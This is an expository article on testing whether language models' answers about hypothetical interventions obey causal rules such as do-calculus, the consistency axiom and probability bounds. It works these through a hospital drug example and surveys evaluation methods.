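# Testing whether a language model's answers change as they should under hypothetical interventions

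## What an intervention is and what it means to ask a language model about one

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. People often ask such programs what would happen if, say, a hospital gave a drug to every patient or a shop doubled its prices. These are questions about interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe their field as the science of understanding what interventions lead to, and they add that it needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying correlations. Under those assumptions, a model's answer about giving the drug to everyone must be consistent with its answers about giving it to nobody, about who gets the drug now and about how those patients fare. A tester can therefore ask a set of such questions and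 check whether the answers change from one to the next as they should.

Causal inference has several formal languages. Most tests of language models use the one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, which starts from a diagram.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In an invented hospital, Z is severe illness, X is taking a drug and Y is recovery, and each is either yes or no. Doctors give the drug mostly to the severely ill, so there is an arrow Z→X. Severe illness makes recovery less likely (Z→Y), and the drug also affects recovery (X→Y). Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The drug presumably works through the patient's blood chemistry, but the graph has no variable for that, so the arrow runs straight from X to Y. Leaving out other variables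 also means assuming that none of them influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.

The graph shows what depends on what, but not how strongly. A structural causal model (SCM) adds that. It has one equation per variable, which produces the variable from its direct causes and from unobserved noise. For the hospital, let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each patient:

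- Z = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.7 + 0.2X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

Half the patients are severely ill. A severely ill patient gets the drug with probability 0.8 and a mildly ill one with probability 0.2. In each group the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the intervention do(X=x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In the hospital example, computing do(X=1) means replacing the second line with X = 1 and solving the equations again. This removes the arrow from Z to X in the graph, because severity no longer affects who takes the drug.

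The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. Normally the knob and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This affects how the meat cooks but does not turn the knob, because an intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Randomised trials aim to do the same thing by letting a coin flip, rather than a doctor's judgement, decide who takes the drug. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the same encyclopedia, describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way and has no essential connection with human action.

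### A drug that looks harmful and helps

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the hospital and turn out exactly as the probabilities predict.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severely ill (500) | 200 of 400 recover (0.5) | 30 of 100 recover (0.3) |
| Mildly ill (500) | 90 of 100 recover (0.9) | 280 of 400 recover (0.7) |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 recover (0.58) | 310 of 500 recover (0.62) |

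Judging from the bottom row alone, the drug looks slightly harmful, because 58% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 62% of those who did not. In symbols, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.58 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.62, where the bar means "among patients for whom".

If all 1,000 patients were given the drug, the 500 severely ill patients would recover at a rate of 0.5 and the 500 mildly ill at 0.9, which makes 250 + 450 = 700 recoveries. If none were given it, there would be 150 + 350 = 500. So P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.70 and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.50, which means the drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.20.

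Both calculations average the same recovery rates over severity. They differ only in the weights:

- Seeing: P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- Doing: P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The 0.8 is the share of severely ill patients among those who happened to take the drug. The 0.5 is their share in the whole hospital, and forcing the drug on people does not change how ill they were beforehand. The bottom row of the table compares a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one.

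A harmful drug can also look helpful. In a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug mainly to patients who have a natural resistance to the disease. Survival is 0.74 among those who take it and 0.32 among those who do not, but it would be 0.25 if everyone were given the drug and 0.40 if nobody took it.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the same table can support opposite advice under different causal graphs. Suppose the hospital recorded severity after treatment and the drug made the illness severe, so that the first arrow runs X→Z. Every number in the table could stay the same, but forcing the drug on everyone would now also make 80% of them severely ill. The two calculations would then give the same result, and the drug would lower recovery from 0.62 to 0.58.

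### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which the note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels by activity. Seeing covers associations, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Doing covers interventions, such as doubling the price. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen.

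The hospital example shows why counterfactuals need their own level. Suppose a severely ill patient did not get the drug and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered with it. This probability is P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0, Z=1), where Y₁ is her outcome had X been 1. In the SCM above, she did not recover, so her U₃ was at least 0.3. With the drug, she would have recovered if it was below 0.5. The chance of that is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In a slightly different SCM, each patient has one noise number for the treated case and an unrelated one for the untreated case. Her failure to recover without the drug is then no evidence about whether she would have recovered with it, and the answer is 0.5. No experiment on X could distinguish the two models, because both give recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50 and nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently.

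Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every SCM, complete information at one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. Extra assumptions, usually expressed as a causal graph, can make those questions answerable. Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions, determines what we can infer from a given graph.

One sceptic of the framework, a reviewer on Columbia University's statistical modeling blog, agreed with Pearl on several points but did not think the do-operator made sense as a general construct (*"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, 2019). People who build tests for language models have mostly taken the three levels as given. For example, *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adds a "rung 0" for working out which variables cause which, then sorts its 46 causal tasks by level.

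### Putting the question to a model

To test a language model, the tester has to describe the graph, the intervention and the question in words. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) listed every arrow as a sentence of the form "A causes B" and stated that these were all the known causal relationships. Then they announced a perfect intervention on one variable and asked whether some variable would still cause a change in another. They followed work in psychology, where experiments by Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) suggested that people draw different conclusions from an event they observe than from one somebody brought about. Binz and Schulz (2023) adapted those experiments for GPT-3, now a very old model, and it did poorly.

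Ordinary English can leave it unclear whether a question is about an observation or an intervention. "If a patient takes the drug, how likely is recovery?" can be read either way, so 0.58 and 0.70 are both correct answers. "If she had not taken the drug" can lead a listener to infer that she must have been less ill, but a question about an intervention rules out that inference. A test that does not make the outside force explicit may measure how the model resolves an ambiguity.

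A tester also needs a way to get probabilities out of a model. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) treat a model as having its own probability distribution and compare it with the real one. They ask, for instance, whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. If the model's weights are public, they read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Otherwise they repeat the question many times and count the answers. The models they tested did poorly when compared with ten large US population datasets. They infer that such a model's answers about real interventions are not guaranteed to be correct, even if it has the causal arrows right. In the hospital example, a model that puts severe illness at 30% of patients instead of 50%, and makes no other mistake, will wrongly answer 0.78 for do(X=1). To test causal reasoning separately from knowledge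 of the world, it is better to supply the numbers in the prompt.

### What a tester can change

A tester who wants to see whether a model's answers "respond to an intervention" can change three different things, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another.

The tester can change a variable in a story told to the model, without changing the model or any real patient. The prompt describes the hospital and asks about recovery under do(X=1), then under do(X=0), then about severity under do(X=1), which should stay at 0.5. This is a static consistency check, which compares the model's answers to a fixed list of text questions. It can show whether the answers are consistent with each other and with the causal structure in the story. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) puts questions of this type to practical use. A language model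 with fixed weights only answers whether one variable changes under an intervention on another, and a separate program uses the answers to weigh candidate graphs.

Changing the wording of the prompt while keeping the story the same answers another question: does the reply depend on things that ought not to matter? Here the right response is no change at all. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, uses rewording as a control. He replaces a term in one premise of a logic puzzle with an invented word, runs the model again and looks at which steps of its written reasoning come out differently. He also runs a version that turns "All X are Y" into "Every X is a Y". If a step changes under the harmless rewording as well, its sensitivity to the premise proves little. Every new story is also a new string of words, so a test of the first kind needs a control like this one. (Whether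 a hypothetical in a prompt is itself an intervention on anything is in dispute.)

The tester can also leave the question alone and change the model or its surroundings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses do() for changes to a model's input, to its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), to features that researchers extract from those activations, and to its weights. Its running example is refusal of harmful requests. If overwriting the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new kinds of attack. Editing the input is less informative about the inside of the model. According to the glossary in *Copying Before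 Suppression* (2026), such an edit tests whether the model is sensitive to a piece of information, but doesn't identify where or how the model uses it.

Surroundings matter most for agents, which are models that run code and use tools over many steps. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited the data files that an agent had to analyse and left the prompt unchanged. They argue that two agents could take identical steps and give identical answers on the original files, even though only one of them would answer differently if the files were different. Studying the original run cannot distinguish the two agents, so a tester has to change the files. Such a test measures what the output depends on, and a model could do well on it while giving incoherent answers about the hospital, or the reverse.

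### What counts as passing

Testers also disagree about the standard. One standard is answer agreement alone, meaning that a model's own answers are compatible with each other, whether or not they are true. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, then a version with something changed, then a version with the change undone, and they check that the last answer matches the first. This check needs no answer key, and a model can pass it while being wrong both times. A second standard, used in the tests of Kasetty and colleagues, compares the answers with a known causal model, which for the hospital gives 0.70 and 0.50. The third, used by Nakamura and by Zhang and Li, is measured change when the tester actually alters something. The same model can pass one standard and fail another. A model that answers 0.58 and 0.62 to the two do-questions, and also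 answers that the drug makes patients severely ill, is coherent, since it has described the hospital with the arrow reversed. It passes on agreement but fails against the known causal model. Another model might answer 0.70 and 0.50 because it saw this puzzle in training, and so pass both of those tests. It fails the third if it still answers 0.70 after the tester lowers the recovery rate of mildly ill patients on the drug from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces the correct figure to 0.55.

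## The rules that answers about interventions must obey

To check whether a language model's answers are consistent with each other or with a known causal model, a tester needs rules that relate one answer to another. An interventional identity is an equation or inequality that answers about interventions must satisfy, either in every causal model or in every model with a given graph. Rules that assume little apply almost everywhere, but many wrong answers also satisfy them. In the hospital example, the weakest useful rules allow the probability of recovery under do(X=1) to be anything from 0.29 to 0.79, while the graph and the full table fix it at 0.70.

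### Rules that hold whatever the graph

Setting one variable by force still leaves a probability distribution over the others, so the ordinary laws of probability apply. If 0.70 of patients would recover under do(X=1), then 0.30 would not, and a model that answers 0.70 and 0.40 is wrong under any graph. The overall rate must also equal the average of the rates in each group, weighted by the size of the groups under the same intervention:

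P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x))

Lowercase letters stand for particular values, and Σ_z means the sum over the values of Z. The hospital's 0.70 was an average of this kind.

A further rule connects doing with seeing. The consistency axiom holds that if X was in fact x, the outcome under do(X=x) is the outcome observed. As Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain it, an intervention that sets X to the value it already had should not change the response. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 500 took the drug anyway, and 290 of them recovered. Under do(X=1) those 290 still recover and the other 210 still do not. The axiom is silent about the 500 who did not take it, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover with the drug. The total lies between 290 and 790. In general:

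P(x,y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x,y) + 1 − P(x)

The correct answer, 0.70, is within the range of 0.29 to 0.79. For do(X=0), the range is 0.31 to 0.81 and the correct answer is 0.50. Subtracting one range from the other puts the drug's effect between −0.52 and +0.48. That range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show whether a treatment helps or harms.

The word "consistency" has two meanings here. The consistency axiom relates what happened to what would happen under an intervention, while answer agreement means that a model's own answers are compatible with each other. The model that answered 0.70 and 0.40 breaks answer agreement without involving the axiom. Suppose a model instead puts the share of all patients who both take the drug and recover at 0.29, then answers 0.20 for recovery under do(X=1). These answers contradict each other only because the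 axiom implies that the second number can't be lower than the first. The axiom can also fail in practice. If being ordered to take a drug distresses patients enough to slow their recovery, those who would have taken it voluntarily do worse when ordered to take it. The usual explanation is that the order did more than set X.

### Which sets of answers some causal model could produce

Answers can respect these bounds even when no single causal model could produce them all. In *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006) considered the collection of distributions for a set of variables, one for each way of forcing some, all or none of them to fixed values. They proved that some causal model without feedback loops can generate the collection if and only if it has four properties. The result holds even if the graph is unknown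 and some variables are hidden.

- Effectiveness: P(x | do(x)) = 1. Under do(X=1), everyone takes the drug.
- Recursiveness: influence never runs in a circle. If severity affects who gets the drug, the drug does not affect severity.
- Directionality: the variables have an order in which forcing a later one never changes the distribution of the earlier ones. In the hospital, 0.4 of all patients are severely ill and take the drug, and P(Z=1, X=1 | do(Y=1)) is also 0.4.
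- Inclusion–exclusion inequalities: sums of probabilities under different interventions, with alternating signs, must not be negative. For X and Y alone they amount to P(y | do(x)) ≥ P(x,y), P(x | do(y)) ≥ P(x,y), and P(y | do(x)) + P(x | do(y)) ≤ 1 + P(x,y). With X=1 and Y=1 the last one reads 0.70 + 0.50 ≤ 1.29.

The bounds from the consistency axiom are a special case. If X comes before Y, then P(x | do(y)) equals P(x), and the last inequality becomes the upper bound.

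Checking pairs of variables is not enough to establish recursiveness. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives a loop of three variables in which each is affected only by the next, so no two affect each other. A tester who asked only whether A affects B and whether B affects A could miss such a loop, because it appears only when the answers about all three pairs are combined.

The inequalities also limit what a model can answer about combinations of interventions. Suppose the hospital flips a coin for each patient and sends half of them a letter, W, reminding them to ask about the drug. The second line of the SCM becomes X = 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.2W + 0.6Z, which leaves the original table unchanged on average. If everyone got a letter, 0.36 of all patients would take the drug and recover. If everyone got the drug, 0.35 of all patients would have a letter and recover. As things stand, 0.18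 have a letter, take the drug and recover. The rule for a joint intervention is

P(y | do(x,w)) ≥ P(x,y | do(w)) + P(w,y | do(x)) − P(x,w,y)

so recovery with the drug and the letter both forced is at least 0.36 + 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.53. (It is really 0.70.) Tian and colleagues point out that this rule assumes nothing about the graph, the order of the variables or the absence of confounding. It lets answers about two separate interventions constrain an answer about a combination that nobody has asked about yet.

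The four properties are a complete test only when the tester has the full collection of distributions. Each yes-or-no variable can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, so the hospital example with its letter has 3⁴ = 81 distributions. If some are missing, the tester has to work out whether they could be filled in so that all four properties hold. Kang and Tian (2012), in *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, note that the general methods for this are practical only for a few yes-or-no variables.

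If no common cause is hidden, stronger rules apply. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks*, describe three "norms of coherence" for this case: effectiveness, recursiveness and a product rule they call Markov. With severity held fixed, the product rule is

P(x,y | do(z)) = P(x | do(y,z)) × P(y | do(x,z))

For severely ill patients, the rule gives 0.40 = 0.8 × 0.5. If the tester leaves severity out of the list of variables, the rule becomes P(x,y) = P(x | do(y)) × P(y | do(x)), and the correct answers break it because the left side is 0.29 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. This failure shows that X and Y share a cause missing from the list, not that the answers are wrong.

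A violation of the weaker inequalities is more serious. In an experiment, according to Tian and colleagues, it means the system may contain feedback or the interventions may have had side effects. In a language model's answers, it means that no single causal model without feedback fits them all. The answers may contradict each other, or the language model may have interpreted "the hospital gives everyone the drug" to include, say, extra nursing. If a tester can always say afterwards that a bad answer was about the wrong intervention, no answer can count as a failure. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines this circularity in causal models generally, and argues that non-circular readings of "intervention" may allow a causal model to be falsified. A tester can address the problem by stating in the prompt exactly what the intervention changes, before collecting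 any answers.

### What a graph adds

A causal graph adds the assumption that each variable has its own mechanism, and that forcing other variables leaves the mechanism alone. In the hospital with its letter, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

P(z, w, x, y) = P(z) × P(w) × P(x | z, w) × P(y | x, z)

An intervention on X deletes the factor for X, sets x to the chosen value in the other factors and changes nothing else. Each remaining factor gives a stability rule, which is that its conditional probabilities must stay the same after the intervention. For example, P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) must stay at 0.5 if the hospital sends letters to everyone.

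A variable's rule stays stable only if it includes all of the variable's direct causes. If everyone got a letter, 600 patients instead of 500 would take the drug, and the extra 100 would include a larger share of mildly ill people. Recovery among drug-takers would then rise from 0.58 to 0.60, so 0.60 is the correct answer even though the drug works exactly as before.

Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, proved that several ways of stating these assumptions are equivalent. One is the stability of mechanisms. Another concerns missing arrows. Since no arrow runs from W to Y, forcing W makes no difference to Y once Y's direct causes, X and Z, have been set. A third, stated for pairs of variables, requires that changing W does not change Y when everything else is held fixed. The last two versions also need a rule that setting a variable's direct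 causes to given values gives it the same distribution as observing them at those values, as in P(Y=1 | do(X=1, Z=1)) = P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) = 0.5. Without this rule, a graph with a single arrow A→B would place no limit on how B responds to A.

Because the versions are equivalent, a tester can choose whichever questions are easiest to put into words. Stability has to hold under interventions on every set of other variables, and the number of sets grows very quickly as variables are added. The pairwise version needs fewer and simpler experiments, but it has side conditions, including that if two variables separately have no direct effect, they also have none together. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl also consider claims about interventions alone easier to judge than claims that mix interventions with observations. A correct answer about a mixed claim can look like an error. For example, the letter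 cannot affect how ill anyone is, but it changes who takes the drug, so sending it to everyone would lower the share of drug-takers who are severely ill from 0.8 to 0.75.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus uses paths in the graph to determine when one expression can be rewritten as another. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a certain value. This blocks any path through that variable, unless the path's arrows on both sides point into it. A variable where the arrows meet this way blocks the path unless we condition on it or on something it affects.

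Let A be variables already set by force, C variables already observed, and B the variables in question. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, give the rules in a form equivalent to this:

- Rule 1, dropping an observation: P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c), if A and C block every path between B and Y after deleting the arrows into A.
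- Rule 2, swapping an action for an observation: P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c), if A and C block every path between B and Y after deleting the arrows into A and the arrows out of B.
- Rule 3, dropping an action: P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c), if A and C block every path between B and Y after deleting the arrows into A and the arrows into those members of B that do not affect anything in C, directly or indirectly.

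Rule 1 applies to the reminder letter. Forcing the drug on everyone deletes the arrows into X, which cuts W off from the rest of the graph, so P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | do(x)). Recovery under do(X=1) is therefore 0.70 with or without a letter. Among patients observed to have taken the drug, however, recovery is 0.60 for those with a letter and 0.55 for those without. Some patients with letters took the drug because of the letter, so a smaller share of them took it because of illness. A model that treats do(X=1) as an observation would answer 0.60 and 0.55. Rule 1 requires the two answers to be equal, so the tester can spot the error without knowing that the correct number is 0.70.

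Rule 2 gives P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Once we delete the arrow out of X, the only path left between X and Y runs through severity, and conditioning on severity blocks it. Forcing the drug on severely ill patients therefore gives the 0.5 already in the table. If we don't condition on severity, the path stays open and Rule 2 doesn't let us replace do(x) with x, which is why 0.70 and 0.58 differ.

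Under rule 3, P(z | do(x)) = P(z), so half of the patients are still severely ill when everyone is forced to take the drug. The rule does not permit P(z | do(w), x) = P(z | x), because X is a head-to-head variable on the path from W to Z, and conditioning on it opens the path. The earlier shift from 0.8 to 0.75 among drug-takers happened for the same reason.

Back-door adjustment follows from the last two rules and the averaging rule that needed no graph:

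- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability
- = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | do(x)), by rule 2
- = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z), by rule 3

The last line contains no interventions and is the sum that gave 0.70 for the hospital. It works for any set of variables that X does not affect, provided the set blocks every "back-door" path, meaning a path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X. Adjusting for the letter instead of severity gives 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.575, which is further from the truth than making no adjustment.

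Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, proved that do-calculus is complete, meaning that its three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive any causal effect that the graph and the observed probabilities determine. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) proves the same for effects within an observed group, such as patients over 60. If no derivation exists, there are two causal models with the same graph that agree on everything observed but disagree about the effect, so a test question about that effect is bad if its answer key is a single number.

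He and colleagues use the rules to grade formulas written by language models. Their program starts from the model's formula, applies every rewrite the rules permit and looks for the reference answer. On CLadder, a set of causal questions with known graphs, exact text matching graded 58% of the formulas from Mistral-7B, a small older model, as correct. Grading by derivation raised this to 94%, so most of the apparent errors were correct formulas in another form. The graph used in the derivation can come from the question or from the model. If it comes from the model, a successful derivation shows only that the formula agrees with that graph, which may be wrong.

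### A wrong answer that the weak rules accept

The consistency axiom is the best-known rule linking observation and intervention, but its bounds cannot detect the most common confusion in causal reasoning, which is mistaking observation for intervention. Suppose a model answers 0.58 for recovery under do(X=1), having reported the recovery rate among patients who took the drug. That rate, P(y | x), satisfies the bounds in every possible hospital. It equals P(x,y) divided by a number no greater than 1, so it is never below the lower bound, P(x,y). The same argument applied to non-recovery shows that it never exceeds the upper bound.

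Knowing part of the graph narrows the bounds a little. If the tester knows about the letter but has no record of severity, rule 1 requires the bounds to hold separately for patients with and without a letter. The patients with letters give 0.36 to 0.76 and those without give 0.22 to 0.82, so the narrower range applies, and the answer 0.58 still passes. The inequalities that Kang and Tian derive for graphs with hidden variables include these bounds, but they warn that their list is not complete. For this graph, there can be tighter limits that their inequalities do not imply.

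| What the tester knows | Recovery rates allowed under do(X=1) | Does 0.58 pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who took the drug and who recovered | 0.29 to 0.79 | Yes |
| The same, plus the graph and who got a letter | 0.36 to 0.76 | Yes |
| Who took the drug and who recovered, and that it never prevents a recovery | 0.60 to 0.79 | No |
| The graph and everyone's severity | 0.70 | No, by 0.12 |

The third row comes from *Probabilities of Causation*. If the drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it, then giving it to everyone cannot lower the recovery rate below the present overall rate of 0.60. A model therefore contradicts itself if it answers that the drug never harms anyone in this way but gives 0.58 as the recovery rate when everyone takes it. The tester can detect this contradiction without a graph.

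Asking the model more questions can rule out answers, just as adding assumptions can. Suppose the model also answers that half of the patients are severely ill under do(X=1), and that the recovery rates under do(X=1) are 0.5 for the severely ill and 0.9 for the others. Those answers imply an overall recovery rate of 0.70, so its answer of 0.58 violates the ordinary law of total probability. If the model instead answered that the drug makes 80% of patients severely ill, as in the hospital with the arrow reversed, its answers would be consistent, and we could reject them only if we knew the graph.

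### Rules for counterfactuals

Claims about a particular patient obey stricter rules, because one patient has one outcome where a population has a rate. Halpern lists the main ones, building on earlier work by David Galles and Pearl. Effectiveness carries over: had she taken the drug, she would have taken the drug. Composition is the rule that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. If sending a patient the letter would lead her to take the drug and recover, then sending her the letter and also making her take the drug would lead her to recover. With no letter involved, composition is simply the consistency axiom. (Composition along a chain of causes makes a useful check on a model's own answers.)

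Reversibility matters in models with feedback. Suppose that fixing the price of bread at £2 would lead shops to sell 100 loaves, and that fixing sales at 100 loaves would lead to a price of £2. Then, with neither fixed, the price is £2 and sales are 100. This holds if the equations have exactly one solution whatever is fixed. In models without feedback, reversibility follows from composition and recursiveness, so testing it adds no independent check.

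Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, proved that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without feedback. Halpern later revised the proof, which relied on logical connectives missing from their formal language. Galles and Pearl also compared their rules with those of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals by asking what is true in the possible worlds closest to our own. The causal account adds no restrictions to Lewis's when there is no feedback, but it adds reversibility when there is, so a person could accept Lewis's logic and still give answers that violate reversibility.

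Individual counterfactuals must also average to the interventional distribution. If e stands for what was observed about a patient, and Y_x for her outcome had X been x, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(Y_x = y | e) × P(e)

Both SCMs from the discussion of seeing, doing and imagining pass, the one with shared noise for the treated and untreated cases and the one with unrelated noise.

| What happened | Patients | Would recover with the drug, shared noise | Would recover with the drug, unrelated noise |
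| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took it, recovered | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| Took it, did not recover | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not take it, recovered | 310 | 310 | 267 |
| Did not take it, did not recover | 190 | 100 | 143 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

The two columns have different rows but the same totals, so we can't use the averaging rule to choose between them, though we can use it to catch a model whose individual counterfactuals add up to 600. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) call the rule "interventional consistency", which is a third meaning of "consistency". They say that any well-defined method of counterfactual inference should satisfy the rule, and they prove that their method does. Their counterfactuals are about the agent's own behavior, such as what an agent that hid from a bear in a text game would have done if it had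 met a lion instead.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, offer axioms that treat interventions and counterfactuals as separate ideas, neither of which needs the other, rather than deriving counterfactuals from interventions. A tester who preferred that framework would presumably have to justify the averaging rule separately.

A tester can still ask about individuals without choosing one of the SCMs, by accepting a range of answers. What is the probability that the drug is both necessary and sufficient for a patient's recovery, so that she would recover with it and not without it? Tian and Pearl proved that this probability, PNS, has the limits

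max(0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y | do(x)), 1 − P(y | do(x′)))

where x′ means not taking the drug. With 0.70 and 0.50, PNS lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Patients who recovered with the drug, or failed to recover without it, are the only ones who could be of this type, and they make up 0.29 + 0.19 = 0.48 of the total, so the top of the range falls to 0.48. Applying the limits separately to severely and mildly ill patients and averaging lowers it to 0.4. The SCM with shared noise gives 0.2 and the one with unrelated noise gives 0.31. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the answer is exactly 0.2. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives limits for variables with more than two values, such as a drug with several doses.

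PNS is also tied by an equation to two other probabilities. PN is the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. PS is the probability that a patient who did neither would have recovered with it. The equation is

PNS = P(x,y) × PN + P(x′,y′) × PS

With shared noise, PN is about 0.34 and PS about 0.53, which gives 0.29 × 0.34 + 0.19 × 0.53 ≈ 0.2. The unrelated-noise model has different values for PN, PS and the weighted sum, but they also satisfy the equation. The equation is therefore a good way to check whether answers agree with each other when there is no single correct answer to compare them with.

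Even a full causal graph and unlimited observations may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a small example with a cause T, set by a coin flip, and noise U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both models, Y = U when T is 1. When T is 0, Y is U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second. The models produce identical data, but if we observe T = 0 and Y = −0.3, the first implies that Y would have been 0.7 had T been 1, and the second implies 0.3. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this ambiguity disappears if Y is a single number that always rises smoothly with the noise. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extend the idea to outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. A prompt that asks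 for one exact counterfactual therefore has to list the graph's arrows and also either describe the mechanism or state an assumption such as "the drug never prevents a recovery".

### What satisfying a rule means when answers are noisy

These rules relate exact quantities, but a language model may answer 0.68 on one request and 0.73 on the next. Each term in a rule therefore stands for the model's average answer to that question over repeated requests with the same wording and settings. The residual is the amount by which these averages violate the rule. For an equation L = R, it is |L − R|. For an inequality L ≤ R, it is L − R if that is positive and zero otherwise.

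The tester chooses a tolerance before seeing any answers, then calculates a confidence interval for the residual. The answers satisfy the identity if the whole interval is at or below the tolerance, and violate it if the whole interval is above. If the interval straddles the tolerance, the result is undecided and the tester needs more samples.

Suppose the prompt supplies the hospital's table, so that back-door adjustment gives exactly 0.70, and the tolerance is 0.03. After 100 requests, the average answer is 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.68. The interval for the residual is therefore 0.02 to 0.06, which includes values on both sides of the tolerance, so the test is undecided. If the average is still 0.66 after 1,600 requests, the interval for the residual narrows to about 0.035 to 0.045, and the model has violated the identity. If the model had also supplied the numbers on the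 other side of the equation, their noise would widen the interval.

Repeating the question does not remove rounding error. If a model answers only in tenths, each answer can be off by 0.05, and so can a weighted average of such answers. The two sides of the back-door equation can then differ by 0.10 through rounding alone. A model that confuses seeing with doing would round 0.58 to 0.6, which differs from the correct figure by 0.10, a gap that rounding could explain. The tester should ask for two decimal places or choose a story in which the answers for seeing and doing are further apart.

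A model's average answer can satisfy the identity even when none of its individual answers does, as when the identity requires 0.70 and the model answers 0.60 half the time and 0.80 the other half. The results should therefore include the spread of the answers as well as the residual, however the tester later turns residuals into a score.

Composition and the other rules about single patients must be scored differently because the answers are yes or no. The natural measure is the share of cases in which the conclusion holds, among those where the premises hold. If cases where the premises fail counted as passes, a model that always answered that the letter would not lead a patient to take the drug would get full marks for composition on every question whose premise is that it would.

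## How a set of consistency checks is built and scored

Checking one identity reveals only some mistakes, so testers usually check several at once with a battery, a planned set of related questions that they score together. The battery's grid is the set of variables, values and combinations that the questions cover. Much of the work on scoring comes from forecasting, where nobody knows the right answers yet, but the methods also apply to interventions.

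### Choosing the story and the questions

The tester first picks a story and decides whether to tell the model its causal graph. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses stories such as one about a lab that tested 500 batteries. The prompt gives the number that kept most of their capacity, broken down by charging speed and production line. It then supplies the graph by saying that technicians chose the speed and telling the model to assume that the production line is the only factor that affected both speed and capacity. Under that assumption, the probability that a battery keeps most of its capacity would be 0.526 if slow charging were imposed on every battery, while the rate among batteries that technicians chose to charge slowly is 0.598.

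If the tester withholds the graph, only the rules that hold in every graph apply, and some confused answers become defensible.

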